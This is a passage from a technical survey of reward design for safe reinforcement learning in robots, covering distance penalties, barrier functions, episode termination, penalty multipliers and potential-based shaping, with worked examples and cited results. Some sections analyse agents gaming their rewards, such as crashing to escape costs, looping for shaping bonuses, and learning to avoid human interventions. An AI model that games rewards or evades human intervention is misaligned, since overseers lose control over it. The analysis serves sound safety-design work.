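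Haque and colleagues combined this penalty with a reward for moving away from obstacles and a map of safe positions that guided exploration. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a moving cube or lift a bar off a conveyor belt while other objects moved nearby. The full method succeeded in 89% of cube runs and 98% of bar runs, and collided in 5% and 1%. Without the two distance-based rewards, success fell to 79% and 90%, and collisions rose to 12% and 7%. On a real arm, the full method removed the bar in nine of ten trials and collided in one, compared with six successes and three collisions without the distance-based rewards.

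The weakness of a distance penalty is that it also penalizes safe movement near obstacles. Suppose the delivery robot's short route passes through a doorway instead of a busy corridor. The robot never touches the frame, but for three steps it has 0.2 m of space on each side. With one sampled point per side and the numbers above, the total penalty for the doorway is 2.9. This is less than the 4 that the robot would lose by taking the detour, so it drives through. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 5.7 and the robot takes the detour. If the detour is closed and β is above 0.56, the robot gets a higher return by standing still for the whole episode, even though it could pass through the doorway safely.

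The gap between Hao's pillars was 63.7 mm at the training radius, so an arm passing between them was inside both 80 mm margins. The average clearance of 47.9 mm is more than half the gap, which suggests that the arms usually went around both pillars. Doubling the weight of the distance term nearly eliminated collisions, but three of ten arms then failed to learn to reach the goal. A low collision rate can therefore be misleading. One comparison method in Haque and colleagues' study collided in 3% of cube runs but succeeded in only 5%. On the real arm it removed no bars, because it stayed away from the cluttered area.

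The total penalty also depends on how long the robot stays near the obstacle. Crossing the doorway in two steps instead of three reduces the penalty by a third, so this kind of penalty can encourage the robot to speed up where it should slow down.

For robots manoeuvring in tight spaces, a designer may prefer to penalise only contact. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a car-like robot a reward of 500 for escaping, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. Small rewards for driving, turning and moving towards the exit discourage the robot from staying still. These rewards have to stay small because the robot can also get some of them by moving about without escaping.

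### A charge derived from a control barrier function

A distance penalty treats a robot driving alongside a wall in the same way as one driving into it. A control barrier function takes the robot's motion into account. It is a smooth function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a round obstacle centred at *x*<sub>0</sub> with a safe distance δ, a common choice is

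$$h(x) = \lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2 - \delta^2 .$$

The robot must choose its actions so that

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining margin. For example, let *h* be the distance in metres to a line in front of a wall, and let α(*h*) = *h* per second. The robot may approach the line at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m away and at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. At the line it may not move any closer, but it can drive parallel to the wall at any speed. A robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition stays safe.

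A designer can turn this condition into a penalty by calculating the smallest change to the agent's action that would satisfy it and basing the penalty on the size of that change. The agent then learns which movement was wrong, and by how much, before any contact. The calculation requires the obstacle's position and a model of how the robot moves. Setting the safe distance δ too large can also close off narrow passages. The middle of a doorway 0.8 m wide is only 0.4 m from each post, so with δ = 0.45 m the whole doorway counts as unsafe.

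Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, tested a penalty of this kind on a simulated robot in a square arena with one obstacle. The agent controlled the robot's turning, while its speed was normally fixed at 0.2 m/s. Reaching the goal earned 10, and collisions cost 10 without ending the episode. Within 0.45 m of the obstacle's centre, the agent also received

$$r = -\big(|v_{\text{safe}} - v| + |\omega_{\text{safe}} - \omega|\big),$$

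where *v* and ω are the intended speed and turning rate, and the "safe" values are the corrected ones.

The agent with the barrier penalty moved randomly and learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. An agent without the penalty also failed. A third agent received the same rewards for goals and collisions, but early in training the barrier function also corrected its actions near the obstacle. This correction fell to zero by the end of training, and the agent learned both to reach the goal and to avoid the obstacle.

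Guerrier and colleagues suggest that a single reward may not be enough for such tasks. Their results support a narrower explanation. The third agent ended training with no corrections and the same basic reward as the agents that failed, so that reward described the task well enough, but an unguided agent could not learn from it. The collision penalty accumulated for as long as the robot stayed in the obstacle. Driving straight across took at least 20 steps, for a total penalty of at least 200, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a barrier penalty would work alongside a milder collision penalty.

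### What ending the episode adds

In the two-route example, a robot that hit someone paid the penalty and then carried on to its goal. Suppose that a collision happens after two steps and ends the episode. The robot then loses the goal reward *G* as well, but saves the two remaining steps. The expected return of the short route becomes

$$(1-q)(G-4) + q(-2-p) = G - 4 - q(G - 2 + p) .$$

The detour returns *G* − 8, so it is better when

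$$p > \frac{4}{q} - G + 2 .$$

With *G* = 10 and *q* = 0.1, ending the episode on contact lowers the threshold from 40 to 32. At *G* = 100 the robot takes the detour without any penalty, because the risk of losing the goal is enough. The reduction is always *G* − 2, the return that the robot would still have earned after the collision, so it makes less difference when collisions are rare. At a risk of 1% and *G* = 10, the threshold falls only from 400 to 392.

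Many standard benchmarks rely on this lost return. In the versions used for *SafeExplorer* (2026), the simulated HalfCheetah robot loses 1 on the step that ends an episode in failure, and the four-legged Go1 receives 0. Another robot, Ant, still receives its usual bonus of 1 on that step for being in a healthy state, minus small penalties for control and contact.

Ending an episode can also remove more return than the designer intended. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an agent whose episodes end when a human expert stops it. Even with no penalty for being stopped, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The fix was to end the episode but still count the estimated value of the next state, so that the agent did not treat its future reward as lost.

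*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) calls this effect a "hidden collision penalty". The paper describes training a small racing car that recovers from collisions automatically and drives on. On one simulated track, recovery took 38 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay should reduce the value of future driving by about 32%, but a learner that treats the collision as the end of the episode assigns that driving no value. The hidden penalty is the difference between these two losses, so it is larger when recovery is faster.

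They compared three ways of treating collisions during learning. After training, these shares of test runs ended in a collision:

| Treatment of a collision | LabTrack | Moscow Raceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Recovery takes no time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recovery takes its actual time | 3% | 30% | 33% |

With instant recovery, a collision reduced the return too little and the car drove too aggressively. Treating a collision as final reduced the return more, yet the car still crashed in most runs. Honda and colleagues found that this second method's value estimates smoothed over the sudden drop just before a collision, where accuracy mattered most. The third method, which counted the recovery time, had a shallower drop to learn. It also subtracted the average reward to stabilise training. Without that step, its collision rates were 50%, 97% and 93%,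 so counting the recovery time correctly was not enough by itself.

### Crashing to escape costs

Ending the episode discourages collisions only if the agent expects a positive return from carrying on. Suppose the delivery robot is 50 steps from a goal worth 10. Driving there returns 10 − 50 = −40. Crashing on the next step, with a penalty of 20, returns −1 − 20 = −21, which is better. The penalty would have to exceed 39 to prevent this. At a penalty of 20, the robot does better by crashing immediately whenever the goal is more than 31 steps away.

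The same problem can arise early in training, when the agent does not yet know how to reach the goal. In Hao's preliminary runs, the arm trained without the distance term reached a 100% collision rate when contact ended the episode. Hao describes this as a failure to learn. A likely reason is that the arm received a penalty at every step, for up to 100 steps, equal to its distance to the goal plus 0.05, so crashing early reduced its total penalty.

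Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, give two conditions that rule out such crashes when actions have predictable results, there is no discounting and every violation ends the episode:

- The total cost of completing the task safely must be less than the goal reward. Every safe success then has a positive return, and crashing before the goal has a negative one.
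- The penalty must exceed the goal reward. An agent that breaks the rule on the same step as it reaches the goal then still has a negative return.

For the robot 50 steps from its goal, the first condition requires a step penalty below 0.2. Lowering the penalty also weakens the incentive to reach the goal quickly.

Ni and colleagues tested the conditions on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The goal reward was 10, the collision penalty 10.5 and the penalty for each move 0.12. An episode allowed at most 75 moves, so the move penalties could not total more than 9. Reducing the collision penalty tenfold led to more collisions, while raising it tenfold made the agents use more moves. When the move penalty was ten times as large, the agents failed at the task more often, and when it was a tenth as large, they did not learn to save moves.

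### Scaling down future reward

An episode need not end completely when an agent breaks a rule. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm using a method called Constraints as Terminations. Each violation reduces the reward for the current step and all later ones, as if the episode had ended with some probability δ. The robot maximises

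$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right], \qquad \delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},0,1\right).$$

For constraint *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, and *c<sub>i</sub>*<sup>max</sup> is a running estimate of the largest violation in training. The clip function keeps their ratio between 0 and 1. The highest probability, *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>max</sup>, is 1 for hard constraints such as falling over and rises to 0.25 during training for soft ones such as walking too fast. Only the worst violation at each step counts. Once *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>max</sup> has reached 0.25, exceeding a soft limit by half the largest violation makes δ 0.125. Ten such steps, which take 0.2 seconds, reduce all later reward to 26% of its original value.

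The same factor also shrinks any penalties in the reward. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for using too much power, a total of −2. A soft violation at the highest probability changes this to −1.5, and a hard violation changes it to 0. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that constraint violations and penalties often occur together, because the fast, forceful movements that break a torque limit also use a lot of power. The power penalty therefore weakens just when the robot breaks the limit. Violations are not always worthwhile, because the factor shrinks the task reward too, but they raise the return if the reward still to come is negative, as crashing did for the delivery robot.

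Their remedy is to make every reward term non-negative. Instead of losing reward for using power *P*, the robot earns a reward that shrinks as *P* grows. For the legs, this is

$$0.5\, e^{-P/450}$$

per second, with *P* in watts. It equals 0.5 at zero power and 0.18 at 450 watts, and never falls below zero. The rewards for smooth movement and stability follow the same rule, so a violation can only reduce the return from a given sequence of movements.

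A non-negative reward can also encourage waiting if the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal. If the delivery robot earned 1 for every step instead of losing 1, it would do best to wait and reach the goal at the last moment. The lunar robot can earn up to 1.15 per second from low power use and smooth movement while standing still, compared with up to 5 for holding its arm in the right position, but it gains nothing by delaying because its episodes always last 10 seconds.

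In tests under lunar gravity, the robot placed the end of its arm within 3.2 cm and 6.8° of the target on average. It broke no hard constraint in 5,000 episodes on easy, rough ground. A second robot, trained without the soft constraints, exceeded those limits far more often:

| Soft constraint | Time in violation, all constraints | Time in violation, hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
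| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Distance of leg joints from normal posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

These results support the use of constraints, but they do not test the non-negative rewards, because Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a comparison robot with ordinary penalties. The case for non-negative rewards rests on the mathematical argument.

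The robot broke the walking speed limit most often because the limit conflicted with the task. Targets could be up to 2.5 m away, and at the limit of 0.25 m/s the robot needed the entire 10-second episode to cover that distance. It could reach the furthest targets in time only by going faster, which was worth the lost reward because the constraint was soft.

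## Penalty weights that adjust during training

The designer must choose the size of a fixed penalty before training, when the risks and rewards that determine the right size are usually unknown. In the multiplier method, the designer instead sets a limit on the expected cost, such as one collision in twenty trips. Training then raises the penalty weight, called the multiplier, when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit.

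Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the theory of such limits. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published an early version for modern policy learning, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), in 2018. RCPO changes the multiplier much more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each new weight. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, note that RCPO's convergence proof needs additional assumptions, such as that every local optimum meets the limit. Researchers have since used multipliers in many robot benchmarks and to train language models.

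### Raising and lowering the weight

The designer sets a cost limit *d*, and the multiplier λ starts at or near zero. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. The agent improves its policy using the reward *r* − λ*c*, where *c* is the cost.
2. It runs the policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost.
3. The multiplier rises if this cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

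The update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big),$$

where *J<sub>c</sub>*(π<sub>*k*</sub>) is the measured cost and η is a step size. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for violations.

In the two-route example, the detour returns 2 and the corridor returns 6 before penalties, with a collision on 10% of trips. Let each collision have a cost of 1, and let the limit be 0.05. With a step size of 120, λ changes by 120 × 0.05 = 6 per round. If the robot finds the best route for the current λ in every round, training goes as follows:

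| Round | λ | Corridor return, 6 − 0.1λ | Better route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | Corridor | 0.1 | +6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.4 | Corridor | 0.1 | +6 |
| 7 | 36 | 2.4 | Corridor | 0.1 | +6 |
| 8 | 42 | 1.8 | Detour | 0 | −6 |
| 9 | 36 | 2.4 | Corridor | 0.1 | +6 |
| 10 | 42 | 1.8 | Detour | 0 | −6 |

The robot exceeds the limit in each of the first seven rounds because the multiplier λ takes that long to build up. After that, it keeps switching between the two routes. Its average cost over many rounds is 0.05, exactly the limit, but its cost in each round is either twice the limit or zero. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 40 but delays the first detour. At a step size of 12, the robot uses the corridor for 67 rounds before taking the detour.

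The measured cost is also noisy. With 100 trips per batch, the measured collision rate in the corridor has a standard error of 3 percentage points, more than half the limit. If the limit were one collision per thousand trips, most batches from a policy exactly at the limit would contain no collisions, and λ would fall after each of them.

### A tie at the balance point

The multiplier balances at 40, where both routes return 2 after penalties and every mixture of them scores the same, as on the puddle floor. The best policy within the limit takes the corridor on half of all trips, for an average return of 4 before penalties. Always taking the corridor gives the same score after penalties but causes twice as many collisions as the limit allows.

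The balancing weight does not depend on the limit. If the designer lowers the limit to 0.02, the robot should use the corridor on only 20% of trips, but the two routes still tie at a weight of 40. The limit determines how often the robot should take the risk, and the reward *r* − λ*c* does not include the limit.

Massiani and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a discount factor of 0.1 and a risk limit of 0.01. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take an action that pays 1 but leads to failure. If it takes the unsafe action with probability θ, its discounted reward is 0.1θ and its discounted risk is also 0.1θ. The limit therefore allows θ = 0.1. With a penalty *p* for failure, the agent maximises

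$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

The best choice is θ = 1 when the penalty is below 10 and θ = 0 when it is above 10. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so an agent that always fails does as well as one that respects the limit.

This may seem to conflict with strong duality, a theorem often cited in support of multiplier methods. Define the score of a policy as its return minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit:

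$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

A policy within the limit scores at least as much as its return. For any λ, the highest score is therefore an upper bound on the return that the agent can earn while respecting the limit. Strong duality means that the lowest of these upper bounds equals the best such return. In the two-route example, the bound is

$$\max(2,\; 6 - 0.1\lambda) + 0.05\lambda .$$

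The highest penalized score that any policy can reach falls from 6 at λ = 0 to 4 at λ = 40, then rises again. The best policy within the limit also returns 4, so strong duality holds. However, every other mixture of the two routes also scores 4 at λ = 40. Always taking the corridor returns 6 but loses 40 × 0.05 = 2 for exceeding the limit by 0.05. Always taking the detour returns 2 and gains 2 for staying below the limit by the same amount.

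Strong duality guarantees that the right policy is among those with the highest score, but others with that score may break the limit or be needlessly cautious. Massiani and colleagues point out that multiplier-based learning algorithms typically assume the policy they find meets the limit. The problem disappears when the limit is zero and safety is achievable, because any penalty above the threshold then works.

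### Damping the swings

Real agents usually change their policy gradually instead of jumping between routes. Suppose the robot takes the corridor with probability *x* and adjusts *x* a little in each round. When λ passes 40, *x* starts to fall. The cost is still above the limit, so λ keeps rising until *x* reaches one half. By then λ is well above 40 and pushes *x* much lower. The cost is now below the limit, so λ falls and the cycle repeats.

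Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control engineering problem. The standard update is integral control, which reacts to the accumulated error. They add a term proportional to the current error and another that depends on how the cost is changing. For example, a proportional weight of 100 adds 5 to the multiplier when the robot always takes the corridor, so the total passes 40 when the accumulated part is only 35. The proportional term shrinks to zero as *x* approaches one half, which damps the swings. It doesn't remove the tie, so if the designer froze the multiplier at 40 and continued training, nothing in the reward would keep *x* at one half.

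*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the unknown influences on the cost and compensates for them. The standard and PID updates are special cases of its method, which reduced oscillation during training in simulated tasks.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, leave the multiplier update as it is and add a correction to the policy's objective. Let *g* be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and let ∇*g* be its gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy's parameters. While *g* is positive, the multiplier that acts on the policy is

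$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where α is between 0 and 1. The correction comes from the shortest step that would bring the cost back to the limit, and α is the fraction of that step to aim for. Where the cost responds steeply, a small step is enough and a large one would overshoot. Where it responds weakly, the policy has to move further.

For the robot, *g* = 0.1*x* − 0.05 and the gradient with respect to *x* is 0.1. If it always takes the corridor, it must lower *x* by at least 0.5 to meet the limit. With λ = 40 and α = 0.3, the effective multiplier is then 41.5, so the detour is now slightly better and *x* falls. The correction vanishes once the cost is within the limit, so a robot that never uses the corridor still scores only as well as one that uses it half the time.

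Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. One of them was PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the standard multiplier update with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies. The table gives the average time each method took to return below the limit, in epochs of 20,000 steps, and the number of violations:

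| Task | Recovery, PPO-Lagrangian | Recovery, CSPO | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian | Violations, CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 7.1 | 3.1 | 112 | 66 |
| Point Button | 5.1 | 3.7 | 83 | 104 |
| Car Button | 11.8 | 4.5 | 214 | 116 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 5.2 | 122 | 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 8.2 | 110 | 40 |

CSPO recovered faster on all nine tasks but did not always have fewer violations. Its final average cost was below the limit of 25 on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian ended above the limit on four. CSPO's returns were usually among the best, with exceptions such as HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 within the limit and CSPO had 2,008.

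### A penalty that begins before the limit

The correction in CSPO starts only once the agent has exceeded the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties of this kind make training unstable near the boundary. Their method, IP3O, also rewards the agent for keeping its cost below the limit. If *z* is the cost minus the limit, the agent maximises its return minus κ*f*(*z*), where

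$$f(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{z/\alpha} - 1) & \text{if } z < 0. \end{cases}$$

The penalty factor κ stays fixed, but the effective weight on an extra unit of cost changes with *z*. This weight equals κ when the cost is at or above the limit, and shrinks towards zero as the cost falls further below the limit. The total bonus for being safe cannot exceed κα, so the agent has little reason to become ever more cautious.

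The curve also gives the robot a single best mixture of routes. At κ = 60 and α = 0.05, the robot does best by taking the corridor on 30% of trips. This is safer than the limit requires, and its return before penalties is 3.2, a fifth less than the 4 it could have earned within the limit. In general, the best mixture's cost is α ln(κ/40) below the limit, until κ reaches about 109 and the robot stops using the corridor.

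Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O reaches a solution of the constrained problem whenever κ is at least the multiplier at the optimum, which is 40 here. The robot example shows that this cannot be exactly true when κ is above 40. The gap from the constrained solution is small when α is small, but the penalty then begins more abruptly.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three sets of simulated tasks with a limit of 25. It had the lowest overall violations on running tasks with a speed limit, where α was 0.5, and on the Bullet Safety Gymnasium tasks, where α was 1. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, where α was 0.1, it earned competitive or higher rewards but often broke the limit and had slightly more violations than the best method. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 on two of the running tasks also raised rewards and led to frequent violations.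 A designer who uses IP3O still has to choose κ and α, although there is no multiplier to adjust.

### What an average limit permits

An average-cost limit permits violations even when the method works as intended. If each violation has a cost of 1, a robot that exactly meets a limit of 0.05 per trip hits someone on one trip in twenty, and the common benchmark limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Wagner and colleagues consider such limits appropriate for wear or battery use, but not for collisions with people.

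The average can also hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training on a task in which a simulated car has to reach a goal among hazards:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Standard multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst episodes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
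| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The PID multiplier reduced the mean by almost a third compared with no constraint, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse. The fourth method limited the average cost of the worst episodes instead of all episodes. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state, so the agent can become more careful as it uses the budget up. It earned a return of 2.81, compared with 2.96 without a constraint.

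### Training for a limit of zero

If the limit is set to zero, the multiplier can never fall, because costs are never negative. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to take the detour but still makes random moves that cause a collision on 1% of trips. With a step size of 120, the multiplier rises by 1.2 per round while this continues. Once it passes 1,200, standing still is better than the detour, and the robot stops making deliveries. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. The agent may remain unsafe if the multiplier starts low, or too cautious if it starts high.

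Another approach, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), ignores the reward and tries only to reduce cost when no nearby policy meets the cost limit. Wagner and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. The agent has to pass through a state where one action is safe and another is dangerous. An untrained agent sometimes picks the dangerous one, so at first each additional visit adds risk, and CPO never makes the agent visit the state more often. The agent may therefore never learn to use the state safely, even though doing so would earn the highest reward at no cost.

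SB-TRPO has no multiplier. At each update, it calculates the largest cost reduction that a small change to the policy could achieve. It then requires a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and tries to increase the reward while meeting that requirement. In tasks with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version provably converges to the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost.

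Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO and ten existing methods for zero cost. They measured the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe return" that counts every episode with a violation as zero:

| Method | Car Circle: safe episodes | Safe return | Point Goal: safe episodes | Safe return | Car Goal: safe episodes | Safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 | 66% | 1.4 |
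| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 | 75% | 0.23 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 | 82% | −0.73 |

On the two harder tasks, the methods with more safe episodes than SB-TRPO achieved almost nothing or worse. SB-TRPO balanced safety and task performance better, but about a third of its episodes still contained a violation. No method came close to perfect safety on these tasks, which Wagner and colleagues attribute partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates. They recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

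Retraining the existing methods with a limit of 15 made them much less safe on the easier tasks, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, it increased reward modestly but clearly reduced safety.

### When changing the penalty makes no difference

A larger weight helps only if the agent can learn something from the term it multiplies. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) studied tutoring software that chooses what a student should practise next. They rewarded the software for engagement, which a tutor can increase without teaching anything. Three costs measured lack of progress, undemanding exercises and engagement without learning, and each had its own limit and multiplier.

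In a simulation with 25 concepts, Olukola and Rahimi also tried fixed reward shaping with weights from 0.05 to 5. Every weight gave the same return, 34.79, as training without any safety term, and none of the ten training runs met all three limits. Olukola and Rahimi explain that the shaping term depended on how much the student learned at each step. With so many prerequisites, this amount was close to zero, so the term stayed close to zero at every weight. MC-CPO met all three limits in eight of the ten runs.

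This doesn't show that adjustable weights succeed where fixed ones fail. MC-CPO also prevents the tutor from choosing a concept before the student has mastered its prerequisites, and its multipliers acted on the three costs instead of the near-zero learning signal. A fairer test would have applied fixed weights to the same costs and restricted the tutor's choices in the same way.

Olukola and Rahimi also trained tutors in environments built from the records of two real teaching platforms, with limits set 10% below an unconstrained tutor's costs. MC-CPO increased simulated learning per episode by 18% on one and 54% on the other. But even with a 10% tolerance, it met all three limits in none of the runs on the first platform and only 20% of those on the second. The second platform's results are also questionable, because the unconstrained tutor's return and costs match those from an earlier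 simulation with 15 concepts, although the two environments should differ.

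## Potential-based shaping and the order of safety, target and comfort

Penalties, distance terms and multipliers all change which policy earns the highest return. Designers also shape rewards to help an agent find a good policy sooner. A robot rewarded only at its goal may wander for a long time before its first reward, and small bonuses along the way give it something to learn from. Potential-based shaping adds such bonuses in a way that provably leaves the best policies unchanged, so it cannot turn an unsafe best policy into a safe one. This limit matters for HPRS, a robotics method that uses potential-based shaping to rank safety above the goal.

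### Why the added rewards cancel

Suppose the designer of the puddle floor adds a bonus of 5 for every move that brings the robot closer to its dock, and no charge for moving away. From one cell away, docking returns 15, the dock's reward of 10 plus one bonus. Moving back a cell and forward again, over and over, returns 23.7, because the robot collects a bonus on every second move. The best policy is now never to dock. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

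A potential Ψ is a score that the designer gives to each state, such as the negative of its distance from the dock. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Psi(s') - \Psi(s).$$

Moving to a better state now earns a bonus, and moving back again cancels it. Over an episode of *N* steps, the shaped return is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big[R_i + \gamma\Psi(s_{i+1}) - \Psi(s_i)\big] = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i R_i \;+\; \gamma^N\Psi(s_N) \;-\; \Psi(s_0).$$

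When the agent enters a state *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> between the first and the last, it gains γ<sup>*i*+1</sup>Ψ(*s*<sub>*i*+1</sub>), and it loses the same amount when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. In a task that never ends, the term for the last state shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The shaping then lowers the return of every policy by Ψ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which the agent can't change because it doesn't choose where it starts, so the policies keep their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

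Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. In 1975, Porteus had already proved a result similar to the main theorem, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

### A penalty with a refund

Giving the puddle a potential of −5 and every other cell a potential of 0 would not keep the robot out of the puddle. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is −4.5 for entering the puddle and +5 for leaving it. The robot enters on its second move and leaves on its third, so after discounting these rewards become −4.05 and +4.05 and cancel. The short route still returns 7.29 and the detour 5.90, so the best policy still goes through the puddle. An ordinary penalty of 4.5 on entry, with no reward for leaving, would have reduced the short route's return to 3.24.

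With a better potential, the robot can learn to break the rule sooner. In lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) identifies the ideal potential as the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent can choose well by looking only one step ahead. On the puddle floor, the first move of the detour has a shaped reward of -1.39, while the first move towards the puddle has a shaped reward of 0.

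A low potential near a hazard may still reduce violations early in training, when the robot has learned that entering lowers its reward but not that leaving restores it. This effect disappears as the robot's value estimates improve. To get a safe final policy, the designer has to put safety into the original reward, for example with a penalty above 1.54 for entering the puddle. The designer can then add a potential to speed up learning. This does not change the threshold, because the difference in return between the two routes stays the same.

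### The potential where an episode ends

Most training episodes end after a limited number of steps, so the term γ<sup>*N*</sup>Ψ(*s<sub>N</sub>*) remains in the return. Because the agent's choices affect where the episode ends, this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The ending with no reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

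The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends. The last step then cancels the shaping reward the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before the two endings can also have different potentials. The condition applies to time limits too. If an episode stops after 500 steps, the agent's final state needs a potential of zero in that episode but can keep its usual potential in others.

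This rule also prevents a designer from using the potential to penalise a fatal mistake. If the robot breaks down in the puddle and the episode ends there, it never regains the reward it lost by entering, so a potential of −5 would act as a real penalty. Grześ's condition removes that penalty by setting the potential to zero.

### Four kinds of requirement

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, use a potential to build a reward automatically from a list of requirements. HPRS stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. They point out that a self-driving car may have to follow more than 200 rules of differing importance, and that choosing a weight for each by hand is difficult. In HPRS, the designer writes each requirement with one of four operators, and the operator determines its priority:

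| Operator | When an episode satisfies the requirement | Class |
|---|---|---|
| ensure | The condition holds at every step | Safety |
| achieve | The condition holds at some step | Target |
| conquer | The condition holds from some step until the end | Target |
| encourage | Always, but the condition should hold as often as possible | Comfort |

Safety ranks above the target, which ranks above comfort. A task can have several safety and comfort requirements but only one target. Other methods set the order differently, for instance by learning it from data.

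The main example is a car on a walled track. It must never hit a wall (ensure) and should complete a lap (achieve). Five comfort requirements encourage it to stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and change its controls smoothly. These can conflict with the higher-priority safety and target requirements. For example, a car cannot take a tight bend if it always keeps its speed up and steers gently.

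The base reward is 1 when the agent enters a state that satisfies the target condition and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the agent breaks a safety requirement, runs out of time or achieves the target. With a conquer target, the agent continues until the time limit and earns 1 for every step on which the condition holds, so it benefits from arriving early and staying.

With an achieve target and no discounting, the base reward ranks policies only by their chance of reaching the target, so it does not put safety first. A car that finishes 80% of its laps and crashes in the other 20% ranks above one that finishes 79% and stops safely in the rest, because a crash lowers the return only by preventing the car from finishing that lap.

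### Multiplying each score by the scores above it

HPRS writes each condition as *f*(*s*) ≥ 0, where *f* measures how far the state is from breaking the condition. A safety requirement scores 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Target and comfort requirements have a continuous score,

$$c(s) = 1 - \frac{\min(0, f(s))}{l},$$

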